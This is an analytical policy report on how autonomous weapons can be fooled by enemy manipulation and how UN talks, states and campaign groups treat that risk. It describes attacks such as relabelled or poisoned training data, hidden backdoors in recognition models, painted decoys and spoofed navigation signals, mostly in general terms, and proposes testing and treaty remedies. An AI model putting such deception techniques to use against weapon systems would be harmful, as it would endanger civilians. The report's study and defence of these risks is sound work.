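In this version, the enemy only removed some of the true data, without feeding the drone anything false. The software treated the missing data as evidence that nobody was there. A better display might have shown the officer that the drone was receiving no phone signals at all, which would be strange for a village. A scout who had watched the villagers enter the shelter would have been even more useful.

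### Whether operators would notice

UNIDIR's earlier work gives reasons to doubt that operators would notice manipulation. In a paper on cyber operations, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard (2017) warns that enemies can trick sensors in ways people can't see, tamper with training data and corrupt data streams. If a weapon is out of contact, its operators may have no way to tell that someone has compromised it, and a long flight gives the enemy more time to find a weakness.

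Vignard also argues that operators who get used to AI doing strange but effective things lose one of their ways of recognising that something is wrong. One such action was a move that experts called "non-human", which helped the Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. This worry is more serious for software that plans a swarm's movements than for a munition that only looks for launchers, because a munition that dives at a tractor has probably made a mistake.

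Vignard expects that if an enemy turned a weapon against civilians or its owners' side, the owners might ground all weapons of that class while they investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack. That gives an enemy another motive for causing a wrong strike, because one successful trick could take hundreds of weapons out of service.

*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) gives the institute's most detailed account of poisoning. An attacker might change the labels on training pictures, tamper with a public model that a developer later downloads and adapts, or work for a contractor and deliberately train a drone to misclassify targets. Puscas treats poisoning and adversarial examples as cybersecurity problems, as Vignard does with spoofed sensors, but adds that an attacker doesn't have to break into the machine-learning system itself.

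In a hypothetical case in Puscas's report, an armed drone is hunting a convoy of military vehicles, and remote operators must approve its targets. The case has two versions:

- **Altered labels:** an intruder changes which objects the software classes as enemy. The drone reports civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence. The operators are in a hurry, trust the score and approve strikes on the buses.
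- **Painted vehicles:** an attacker who can't get into the software paints military insignia on civilian buses and other markings on the real convoy. The software picks out the buses and misses the convoy. The operators realise what has happened, hold their fire and switch the software off.

In the first version, the operators miss the mistake because Puscas has them rely on a confidence score under time pressure. The buses still look like buses, so anyone who looked at the video should have had a good chance of spotting it. In the second, the operators succeed even though the insignia could fool a person as well as the software, apparently because they look at the vehicles. The case illustrates how much the outcome depends on whether operators examine the target before approving it or only accept the software's classification. Because the operators check differently in the two versions,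 it doesn't show which attack is harder for people to detect.

Even in the better outcome, where the operators spare the buses, the convoy gets away and the drone has lost its recognition software. An enemy who used the paint only to protect the convoy has still succeeded.

### How strong the evidence is

Most of this research is expert analysis. Puscas drew on published studies and interviews with seven experts, and Vignard drew on a 2015 expert meeting and further interviews. These are reasonable ways to find out what could go wrong, but they can't show how often it would happen.

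The reports do cite some tests. Vignard mentions a 2014 review in which the Pentagon's operational test director found nearly all the American weapons tested to be significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. That is strong evidence about hacking, but little evidence about dummies or false signals. Puscas cites a study in which researchers built several versions of an evasion attack in one afternoon, each with fewer than 20 lines of code. This shows that attacking a model can be easy for someone with suitable access, but RAND's experience with printed patterns suggests that the attack might not work on a moving drone in bad light. Puscas acknowledges that many attacks are laborious and that adversarial examples are often not the most plausible threat.

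Vignard claimed in 2017 that there was no way to test and validate systems based on neural networks. That seems too strong, since testers can measure how often a network fails in a specified set of trials.

### Remedies and the place of human control

UNIDIR's most consistent recommendation is better testing. Spazian and colleagues want a significant overhaul of existing testing techniques, which they consider poorly suited to finding an autonomous system's vulnerabilities or estimating how likely those vulnerabilities are to matter. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* (2025), Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues recommend that states adopt high standards of data governance, manage AI systems throughout their life cycle, train personnel rigorously and repeat legal reviews. In the executive summary, they warn of "adversarial attacks"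 and call for stringent security measures, but do not mention poisoning or spoofing.

Data governance means controlling where data come from, who can change them and how people check them. It would help against the intruder who altered the labels, but not against the attacker who used paint. Synthetic data, which developers generate instead of collecting from the world, would also offer only partial protection. UNIDIR has published a primer on the subject, which appears in its 2023 publication list. In principle, generated pictures of launchers in snow could fill a gap in the training data and reduce reliance on outside suppliers. But an attacker could tamper with the generator, and the software may still fail in winter if the generated snow looks wrong.

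Some remedies create new problems. Spazian and colleagues warn that backup systems can make a weapon more complicated, or encourage operators to trust it too much. In another of Puscas's hypothetical cases, a reconnaissance drone navigates partly by camera to reduce the risk from jammed or spoofed satellite signals. The camera software fails over a cluttered landscape, and the drone strays across a tense border, causing an incident that no enemy intended.

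UNIDIR's research mostly treats human control separately from data vulnerabilities, not as a response to them. Persi Paoli and colleagues treat human judgment in critical decisions as an ethical matter and discuss adversarial attacks separately. According to the abstract in UNIDIR's 2021 publication list, a 2016 paper on accidents suggested that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. Spazian and colleagues go further and say that successful human control depends on the system being understandable and predictable. Bad data that make a weapon unpredictable would therefore also weaken human control over it.

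Spazian and colleagues conclude that, because of these technical weaknesses, systems that carry out every step of a mission autonomously are in all likelihood neither feasible, militarily desirable nor lawful. They consider that limited autonomy could be acceptable in certain tasks and conditions. This is the closest the institute comes to deriving limits on autonomy from technical weaknesses. The conclusion is a judgment, though a well-informed one, since they cite a series of exercises that involved 198 experts from 75 countries. The part about feasibility dates from 2021. The conclusion supports limits on use more directly than it supports having a person approve each strike.

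### Turning the advice into a test

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, UNIDIR's 2020 study of predictability, helps explain why the institute sets no pass mark. According to Spazian and colleagues' summary, predictability and understandability are not universally measurable, and developing metrics and standards for them remains an open technical problem.

The institute's research comes closest to a standard in its list of what a legal review must do. Reviewers would have to measure the weapon's reliability where it is meant to be used, identify possible causes of failure, including "adversarial data threats", and model the effects. They would also have to check that training and test conditions closely match actual use, and assess whether the people involved could anticipate or respond to problems. The list names a threat in general terms and implies that reviewers are responsible for checking it.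 But it doesn't specify how closely the conditions must match or how reliable the weapon must be, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

A ministry could fairly easily turn the requirement to assess people's responses into a test. Suppose 20 crews each fly ten simulated missions, and testers manipulate the data in two of the ten. If the crews catch 28 of the 40 manipulated missions, their detection rate is 70%. The testers also need to count false alarms, because a crew could catch every manipulation by rejecting every target, which would make it useless. If the crews wrongly reject 24 of the 160 unmanipulated missions, their false-alarm rate is 15%. The ministry could set a limit for each rate and run the trials with both altered labels and painted vehicles. Testers could also give some crews 30 seconds and others five minutes, to measure how much of the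 failure in Puscas's first version comes from haste.

Vignard also asks whether operators could remotely patch a weapon, recall it or at least trigger a safe shutdown if someone discovers a security flaw while it is already loitering with poor communications. A test centre could check this by launching an unarmed copy and jamming its link.

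## Hacking and data spoofing in the consensus texts of the UN talks

UNIDIR briefs the GGE's diplomats on how bad data can mislead a weapon, but the texts they adopt include little of this. The clearest reference to enemy manipulation is half a sentence in the eleven guiding principles of 2019, which SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, reprints in its yearbook. The elements of a possible agreement that the group adopted in September 2026 appear to contain no such reference.

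### The principle on safeguards

The principle applies when states develop or acquire new weapons based on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons. It lists four things that "should be considered": physical security, "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)", the risk that terrorist groups acquire the weapon, and the risk of proliferation.

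The list is mostly about keeping the wrong people from getting hold of a weapon or breaking into it, so hacking fits well. Data spoofing could cover false satellite signals, but it is listed under cybersecurity, which makes it a poor fit for a heated dummy launcher. The principle doesn't mention jamming. It also applies only to new weapons, so it doesn't cover a newly discovered way to spoof a munition that an army already owns. Under the next principle, which is broader, risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. That could include trials against dummies, but the principle doesn't specify any particular risk.

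A ministry can satisfy the word "considered" with very little effort. Suppose it is buying the munition that hunts launchers. Someone at a project meeting raises spoofed navigation, an engineer replies that protection would cost too much, and the minutes record both remarks. The ministry has now considered the matter, even if trials had shown that spoofing worked every time. Only a ministry that never discussed the subject would clearly fall short, and the principles don't make anyone responsible for checking.

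The principle on human responsibility is separate and uses a stronger verb. CNAS notes that the parties agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained". The stated reason is that machines cannot take over accountability, which would be just as true of a weapon that no enemy could deceive. The principle on human-machine interaction aims at compliance with international law. None of the 2019 principles presents human control as a remedy for hacking, so a government that cites them for that argument is combining two ideas that the drafters kept separate.

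### From the 2023 report to the December 2025 draft

The group's next substantial text was its May 2023 report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the report called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, to train operators, and not to deploy weapons that cannot comply with international law. Such limits would reduce the damage from a deceived weapon, but nothing in Digital Watch's summary suggests that the group chose them for that reason.

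Later that year the CCW's parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or something weaker. The mandate required the group to build on its earlier conclusions, so the 2019 principles still apply even where later drafts omit them.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a rolling text after each round of talks, with versions in July and November 2024, May 2025 and December 2025. Much of the argument was about what counts as an autonomous weapon and how to describe the human role. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British campaign group Article 36, concentrates on loopholes in the definition, such as one for weapons that need only nominal human input after activation. The Congressional Research Service (2025) identifies the definition as the point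 on which the group had reached provisional consensus by November 2024.

The 18 December 2025 version of the rolling text doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. It is unclear whether any earlier version did. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) lists the main changes that the chair explained to observers in January 2026, and security wording is not among them. The observers in Acheson's account didn't ask for any either. Some wanted predictability, traceability and reliability back in the text, and a few objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training.

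An earlier version called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The December draft instead calls for effects that those people can adequately anticipate and control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the chair to restore the earlier wording. For enemy manipulation, the loss of "reliable" matters most, because a commander can anticipate the effects of an unreliable munition, for example by correctly expecting it to dive at most dummy targets.

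### What the December draft would do about a deceived weapon

The GGE on LAWS draft contains measures relevant to enemy interference, although most do not address it directly and the draft does not use the word "hacking".

One measure is meant to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission. If an intruder erases a munition's geographical limits, the system hasn't changed its own parameters, and a human has arguably intervened. The drafters can't have meant to allow that, but they were addressing software that drifts away from its orders.

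The measure on bias has a similar gap. Under it, states should prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", but data poisoning introduces bias on purpose, as when an attacker teaches a recognition model to ignore tanks with a certain patch. An official who read the measure literally could leave such an attack out of the bias review. Some of the same checks would still help, since people who examine training pictures for a shortage of snow scenes might also notice strange labels, but they would probably miss a carefully hidden backdoor.

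States should also make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralise itself. The second option is useful when an enemy jams the link. But the "and/or" means that a weapon with a timer and no means of recall would satisfy the measure, even though its operators could not stop it if they realised before the timer ran out that the enemy had fooled it.

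The draft mentions "the risk of unintended engagements", the Pentagon directive's term, but unlike the directive it doesn't list jamming, spoofing or decoys as causes. Its remedies are understandable interfaces, instructions and training. These would help a supervisor who had some chance of noticing a trick, but they wouldn't make the weapon harder to trick.

The draft's strongest sentence on the subject prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon unless they can foresee and contain the effects of its attacks as far as IHL requires in the setting concerned. A military lawyer could use this to keep the munition that dives at dummies on 60% of passes away from farmland. But the lawyer would first have to know that rate, and the draft says only that states "should" test their weapons, including through realistic simulations in operational environments.

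### The dispute over realistic testing

Delegations argued over the word "realistic" in the group's last week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The UN's transcripts of that week were made by automatic speech recognition, so they are better evidence of what delegations argued about than of their exact wording. According to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico and Australia wanted to restore the word to the paragraph on testing, and Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might work as well. Mexico could also accept an ICRC proposal to refer to representativeness.

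"Realistic" is a better word than "representative" for addressing enemy manipulation. A realistic simulation of wartime farmland should include an enemy trying to fool the weapon, while a representative one need only contain things in their usual proportions, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one object in 20 in the area is a dummy launcher, and testers fly 300 simulated passes in that proportion. The munition encounters 15 dummies and attacks nine. If it makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 9 in 300, or 3%, which sounds acceptable. Once the enemy notices and adds dummies until they make up half of the objects, the rate rises to 30%.

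The draft discussed in that last week again referred to predictability and reliability, along with traceability and explainability. Singapore said that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the first two words set. France, Australia and Singapore proposed qualifying them with "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would have only partly answered the objection, since someone would still have had to decide how much was sufficient. On 3 September, according to another UN transcript, the chair told delegates that he had kept the disputed terms and added an explanation of what they required. He had also softened the duty around them, so that states would only have to ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, not that they actually understand them.

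### The elements adopted in September 2026

Over the next two days, the group dropped these terms and adopted its report, in a session dated 4 September that ran into the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording. Delegations had asked how predictable a weapon must be, but the group deleted the word instead of answering.

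The final version also lost its references to design and development, the stages at which engineers largely decide how easily an enemy can fool a weapon. The chair had already removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or stockpiling weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would dilute existing law. The 2019 principle at least applied to development and acquisition, and it mentioned hacking.

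Neither Human Rights Watch's account nor the chair's summary of the adopted elements mentions hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. The chair gave that summary, which appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, to the committee preparing the Review Conference. He described "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" for different stages of a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects. A short summary could omit a minor clause on security, but would be unlikely to omit a substantial one.

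The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. The wording had changed again, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript of that debate, Israel supported the new order because it thought the old phrase encouraged people to read it as continuous human control over the weapon. In the same debate, the ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. On that view, a commander who has lost the link to a munition may still control its effects through limits set before launch. But if the munition accepts false coordinates, the commander loses control of its effects without knowing it. Requiring control over effects therefore implies requiring some resistance to deception,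 though that conclusion doesn't appear in the summaries of the adopted elements.

The definition, in paragraph 25, may matter more for manipulation than any of the measures. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes it as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts required functional integration. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it. Under the new wording, all of these might belong to the weapon system, and states might have to include them in legal reviews. Sari says it isn't clear whether anyone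 intended this.

If Sari's broad reading is right, it closes a gap that an enemy could use. A reconnaissance drone that mistakes a dummy for a launcher and passes on the coordinates can cause the same wrong strike as a munition that makes the mistake itself, and reviewers would have to examine both. The broad reading also makes reviews much harder. Ten sensors, four analysis programs and five types of weapon can form 200 chains, and an enemy needs to find only one that is easy to fool.

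Another part of the paragraph seems to exclude weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting held hours before adoption, the chair recorded that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. An enemy can scatter the formation or drive decoys into it, and the same weakness presumably applies to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which contains almost the same phrase.

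The elements might not add duties even where they use "must". At the same meeting, Türkiye put on record that it read those paragraphs as restating obligations each state already has.

### How testable the UN texts are

| Question | 2019 principle on safeguards | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Names the threat? | Hacking and data spoofing, but not jamming or decoys | Apparently not |
| Measure and threshold? | None | None, and the group deleted "reliability" |
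| Names who tests? | No | States review their own weapons |
| Failure blocks fielding? | No | Only if the weapon cannot comply with IHL |
| Outsiders see the evidence? | No | No duty; the December draft encouraged states to exchange review practices |

The 2019 principle names a threat but calls on states only to consider it. The 2026 elements restrict weapons that cannot comply with the law, but don't connect that restriction to anything an enemy might do. A state could field the munition that dives at dummies on 60% of passes without clearly breaching either text, at least if it used the munition only over empty sea. It could also field one that nobody had tested against a dummy, and a critic would first have to argue that the state's general duty to review and understand its weapons included such a test.

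The texts omit enemy interference partly because nobody wrote them as technical standards. In the final week, France reminded the group that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and a list of elements can reasonably leave details for later. But the list did include data bias and operators who trust machines too much. Enemy interference is at least as likely in war as either, so the need to keep the list short doesn't alone explain the omission.

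### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55% of its 128 members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol.

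Every party to the CCW can veto a decision. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The conference gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press.

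The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents can't stop it. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. But its resolutions don't bind states, and the countries with the most advanced weapons could ignore a treaty they had not joined. Supporters of the CCW accept its slow pace mainly because those countries take part in it.

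The new mandate gives drafters a chance to put enemy manipulation back in the text. They could require tests to include the kinds of deception an enemy is likely to attempt, and require each state to set a limit on failures in advance and refuse weapons that exceed it. States are very unlikely to agree on a common figure, but the EU's AI Act shows that a rule can require a threshold without specifying the number. The United States would have little ground to object to the testing requirement, since the Pentagon's directive already requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries.

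## Manipulation as a reason for prohibition among states and campaigns

A consensus text at the CCW talks needs every government's agreement, which helps explain why these texts contain so little about enemy interference. In their own submissions, governments can raise whatever worries them. The largest collection of these submissions, with more than 40 individual national replies, is in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report for which the secretary-general, António Guterres, invited every member state's views. At least four governments name hacking or cyberattack as a danger, and at least four others treat security as something to manage through safeguards. None of these eight asks for a ban mainly because an enemy could manipulate the weapon.

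| State | What it names | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Weapons that are "vulnerable to hacking" | A treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control and regulates others |
| Honduras | Technology that is "highly vulnerable to hackers" | Regulation that keeps full human control |
| Pakistan | Weapons that "may also be vulnerable to cyberattacks" | A CCW protocol with bans and restrictions |
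| Serbia | A "real possibility that the systems could be hacked" | A ban, or limits on production and monitoring of use |
| Austria | Cybersecurity and "artificial intelligence-specific vulnerabilities" | A treaty with bans and regulations, with security under the regulations |
| Singapore | "Cyber and adversarial artificial intelligence threats" | Secure design, and a ban only on weapons that can't comply with IHL |
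| Russia | "Unauthorized access" | Protection and testing, with no new legal limits |
| Australia | "Cybersecurity vulnerabilities", as a topic heading | Legal reviews and risk mitigation, also as headings |

### What governments fear from a hacked weapon

Costa Rica, which has no army, worries mostly about criminals. It expects autonomous weapons to encourage cybercrime groups, which could change a weapon's functions and targets and make its behaviour less predictable. Drug traffickers could use such weapons to guard shipments or attack the police. Honduras warns that armed groups want to tamper with the technology and use it against states. An attacker who wants to keep the weapon has to break into it or steal it, so ordinary cybersecurity helps more here than it does against decoys. A ban would leave fewer weapons to capture, but a gang could still hijack a remotely piloted drone, or buy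 a cheap one and add its own software.

Serbia connects hacking with civilian harm and with the difficulty of establishing who is responsible. It mentions hackers and manufacturing defects together, and concludes that "death and destruction are the only guarantee in such situations". Most of its argument about responsibility concerns the missing link between a commander's decision and the strike, but hacking also makes it hard to tell whether the weapon's owner intended the strike.

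If one country's autonomous munition sank another country's coastguard vessel, the owner could blame a hacker. The victim couldn't easily check this claim, because the owner would hold the software and logs, and would have reason to say the same thing if it had ordered the strike. A remotely piloted drone raises a similar problem, though investigators could question its pilot. Tamper-resistant logs that a neutral body could inspect would help in both cases.

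Pakistan's main security concern is escalation. It warns about fighting at "machine speed" in regions with "a history of accidental launch incidents", presumably referring to March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India admitted the mistake two days later. An automated system might have retaliated before then. Pakistan mentions cyberattacks separately and doesn't connect them with escalation. Doing so would strengthen its case, because accidents happen at random, while a third party that wanted a war could hack a weapon during a crisis.

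These governments mostly picture an intruder breaking into a computer. The United Nations' summary of the replies lists "malicious cyberactivity" among the technological risks. It also lists decisions based on incorrect or misinterpreted information, which could include a strike on a decoy. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a later report mainly about uses other than autonomous weapons, adds data poisoning. Neither list names jamming or decoys. Singapore comes closest to covering the whole problem, because designing for adversarial threats to AI would include inputs that an enemy can supply without breaking in.

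Costa Rica, Honduras, Pakistan and Serbia cite no test or incident to support their warnings about hacking. Ireland supports its concern about bias much better, citing a review of 133 biased AI systems, of which 59 showed gender bias. The review covered only systems already known to be biased, so it doesn't show how common bias is in AI generally, but other governments can check it. The four warnings about hacking are plausible and show what governments worry about, but they aren't evidence of how often such attacks would succeed.

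### Whether the proposed bans would cover a hackable weapon

A government could still favour a ban whose wording happens to cover weapons that are easy to manipulate. Switzerland comes closest. In its reply to the United Nations, it says it wants to prevent weapons that aren't reliable or predictable enough, or that "could function outside of their defined parameters". A munition that crosses its boundary because of false satellite signals is functioning outside its parameters. Taken literally, though, "could" would ban nearly every weapon that contains software, since a skilled enough intruder could change almost any of them. The Swiss presumably mean weapons that are reasonably likely to function this way, and a treaty would have to specify how likely.

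The Philippines would ban weapons whose autonomous functions are "designed to be used outside the scope of meaningful human control". This wording depends on what the designers intended, and nobody designs a weapon for the enemy to take over. A munition with very poor security could therefore escape the ban as long as its designers meant a commander to control it.

Costa Rica's proposal falls somewhere between these. It would ban weapons whose functions people cannot predict, and Costa Rica argues that hacking makes weapons less predictable. A lawyer could combine these points to argue for banning weapons that are easy to hack, but Costa Rica doesn't. The argument would also need a measure of predictability, which states have failed to agree on.

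Definitions narrow some of the bans further. Germany supports a ban only on weapons that can set their own objectives and allow no further human intervention. It classes the Patriot as "automatic" because its algorithms are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Determinism does little to protect the Patriot against deception, because an enemy who learns which false track makes it fire can expect the same track to work again.

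Russia's definition excludes "ammunition", so any rules based on it might not cover the munition that hunts launchers. Neither exclusion depends much on how easily an enemy could fool the weapon.

Some governments would use regulation to deal with weapons that go wrong. Luxembourg wants commanders to have a "kill switch" for a weapon that acts against their will. This could stop a hacked weapon, if the hacker hasn't disabled the switch. It also gives the enemy something new to attack, because anyone who learns to send the shutdown signal can disarm the weapon.

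### Governments that accept the risk but reject a ban

In its reply to the United Nations, Russia calls for safeguards including "maximum protection against unauthorized access", tests in near-real conditions, trained operators, and a way for the operator to end a mission in an emergency. But it sees "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions and would leave the form of human control to each state. It also allows an "upper-level control system" to intervene in place of a human operator. If one such system controlled many weapons, an enemy who broke into it might gain control of them all.

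Russia argues that a universal mechanism for reviewing weapons would be futile, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I doesn't specify how states should review new weapons or require them to publish the results. New Zealand concludes from the same gap that reviews are insufficient without specific rules and limits. New Zealand has the better argument. The lack of a common procedure in the 1977 protocol is no reason to think that a new treaty couldn't create one, although it may suggest that some states would refuse to join.

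National review can be effective. Sweden, which favours a ban on weapons that can't comply with IHL, has a body that reviews every proposed weapons project and can ask for more tests, demand changes or reject the weapon. If the munition dived at most dummy launchers, this body could refuse it or limit where the army used it. But the body assesses whether a weapon can comply with the law, so its members would have to decide for themselves how easily a weapon can be deceived and still meet that standard. The review also doesn't protect Swedes from other countries' weapons.

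The United States holds that "existing international humanitarian law already provides the applicable framework". With Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it submitted a CCW working paper of draft articles that apply existing law to autonomous weapons. The articles allow a combatant to rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and in light of the information available at the time. A commander who has taken proper precautions may therefore have acted lawfully even if the munition is drawn to a dummy launcher and kills a family.

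Commanders who choose targets themselves can also comply with the law and still fall for enemy tricks, because compliance depends on their decisions. The United States argues that practical steps in design and development reduce "the risk of unintended engagements". The Pentagon's directive includes enemy deception among the possible causes of such engagements. It is reasonable for the law to govern decisions and for designers and developers to reduce the risk of deception, provided that somebody in each country takes those steps.

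The Americans also point out that armed forces have used weapons such as the Patriot for decades "without legal controversy". That record is weak evidence of safety, because Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Israel makes the most direct legal argument. It denies that international law requires human control over weapons, and treats predictability and reliability as practical matters that may help users follow the law. It also objects to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone, without considering where and how its owner will use it. On this view, how easily an enemy could manipulate a weapon matters only if it would lead to an unlawful attack in a particular setting. This position is coherent, but a commander can't apply it without knowing how the weapon reacts to deception, and Israel doesn't specify who must find that out.

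India is less dismissive of new measures. It supports action to reduce risks, but wants any agreement to respect "national jurisdictions and competence" and avoid stigmatising the technology. The United Kingdom sees "no gap" in how the law applies to autonomy, and says possible threats should help determine the type and timing of human involvement. Both positions allow strict testing against enemy manipulation without committing either government to it.

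### The campaigns' main arguments

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The headline argument in *Next steps for treaty on killer robots* (2024), the coalition's response to Guterres's report, is that machines targeting people is, in his words, "a moral line that must not be crossed". Like the argument from dignity, this doesn't depend on the weapon making a mistake.

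In a 2025 submission on military AI, Stop Killer Robots argued that AI systems inevitably reproduce racism, sexism and other social biases. It also objected to "digital dehumanisation", meaning reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions that harm them. The campaign could apply the same reasoning to manipulation as to bias, arguing that promises of better engineering don't justify using a weapon with a dangerous flaw that developers can't remove. The evidence that the flaw is permanent is arguably at least as strong for manipulation, since researchers have repeatedly broken defences against adversarial examples.

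The other groups also prioritize different arguments, and manipulation is at most a supporting one in their campaigns. Human Rights Watch has relied heavily on the accountability gap, and the British group Article 36 concentrates on meaningful human control and on loopholes in definitions. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, warned in a 2015 open letter that autonomous weapons would become cheap, reach the black market and end up with terrorists. That risk doesn't depend on hacking, because the terrorists would have weapons of their own.

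The groups have good reasons not to make hacking their main argument. A focus on hacking would invite governments to offer more secure weapons, and the argument would apply equally to remotely piloted drones, which the campaign isn't trying to ban. The campaign would also need evidence from military systems, much of which is secret.

The campaign's allies may not all support the argument from manipulation. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that Stop Killer Robots found 47 states supporting some form of prohibition or regulation in the submissions to the 2024 report. That figure includes states that would mainly regulate, and it does not show how many were worried about hacking. The association lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries opposed to or undecided about a treaty.

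### A torpedo in an empty sea

The argument that states must ban a weapon because an enemy can hack it is easiest to test on a weapon that could do little harm. Suppose a navy moors a launcher with a single torpedo on the seabed, in deep water that the navy has closed to all other traffic. The torpedo attacks only submarines and has a range of 8 km. A pressure switch cuts its motor if it rises to within 100 metres of the surface. The launcher has no radio link, and it shuts down after 30 days.

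An enemy could still waste the torpedo with a decoy, or bribe a dockyard worker to load a false target profile before the navy lays the launcher. But the torpedo couldn't reach a ship on the surface, whatever its software did. The worst likely result is the loss of a friendly submarine and its crew after straying into the area. The navy can reduce that risk by keeping its own submarines away, as it would from a minefield.

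The torpedo can be hacked, but that alone doesn't seem to justify a ban. The argument also has to show that manipulation could cause serious harm and that no practical limit could prevent it. Both are more plausible for a remotely piloted bomber over a city than for this torpedo, even though the bomber isn't autonomous. Vulnerability to hacking is therefore a poor criterion for deciding which weapons a treaty on autonomy should ban.

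The example depends heavily on the pressure switch. Suppose software enforces the depth limit instead, and the dockyard worker removes the limit and sets the torpedo to attack the first surface ship it hears. Civilian ships sometimes ignore closures. Even if the chance that one is within range at any given moment is only 1%, the torpedo can wait, and the chance that one comes within range at some point during the 30 days might be 40%. If the sabotage has a 5% chance of success, the risk of an attack on a civilian ship is 5% × 40%, or 2%. Using the 1% figure would have given 0.05%, which is 40 times too low.

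Autonomous warfare at sea may also do more harm than a navy assumes. The Philippines told the United Nations that some people consider autonomous submarine warfare relatively desirable because few people are at risk underwater. At a meeting in Manila, representatives of Pacific island states had objected that damage to marine life directly affects their livelihoods. Their objection is a good reason to count environmental harm, but it applies to any torpedo, autonomous or not.

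### The campaigns' best reply

The campaigns could first reply that they don't hold the position the torpedo example refutes. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by the campaign's research team, Automated Decision Research, opens with a joint appeal from Guterres and the president of the ICRC for "specific prohibitions and restrictions". A treaty containing both might resemble Fiji's proposal in the 2024 report, which would ban weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and limit the area and duration of the others. The torpedo could remain legal under those rules.

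This reply succeeds, but anyone who makes it concedes that being hackable isn't enough to justify a ban. A more ambitious reply is that other countries can't check the limits that make the torpedo acceptable. From outside, a launcher with a pressure switch looks the same as one that relies on software. A hard-pressed navy might also move the launchers into a busy strait, or extend the 30 days to a year. A ban on a whole class of weapons is easier to monitor than a promise about how each one works, because inspectors or journalists who find a banned weapon don't need to examine its code.

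States have accepted this reasoning before. The CCW's amended protocol on mines lets armies use some anti-personnel mines inside fenced and monitored areas, but the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits them even there. The treaty's supporters had seen how often fences fell down and armies lost their maps. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia, so states may still abandon a simple rule when they feel threatened.

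Manipulation strengthens the case for a class-wide rule. Even if an army sincerely intends to keep a munition over empty water, an enemy may be able to hack or spoof it into leaving. Only limits that would survive such an attack should count as reasons to exempt a weapon from a ban.

A treaty could require states to test for this. Testers would give a red team full control of the weapon's software and navigation signals, then check whether the team could make the weapon reach any place where civilians were likely to be. A munition with fuel for 40 km, launched 60 km from the nearest town or shipping lane, would pass however badly its software failed. One with fuel for 200 km would fail the test, and its owner would need some other physical safeguard before using it there.

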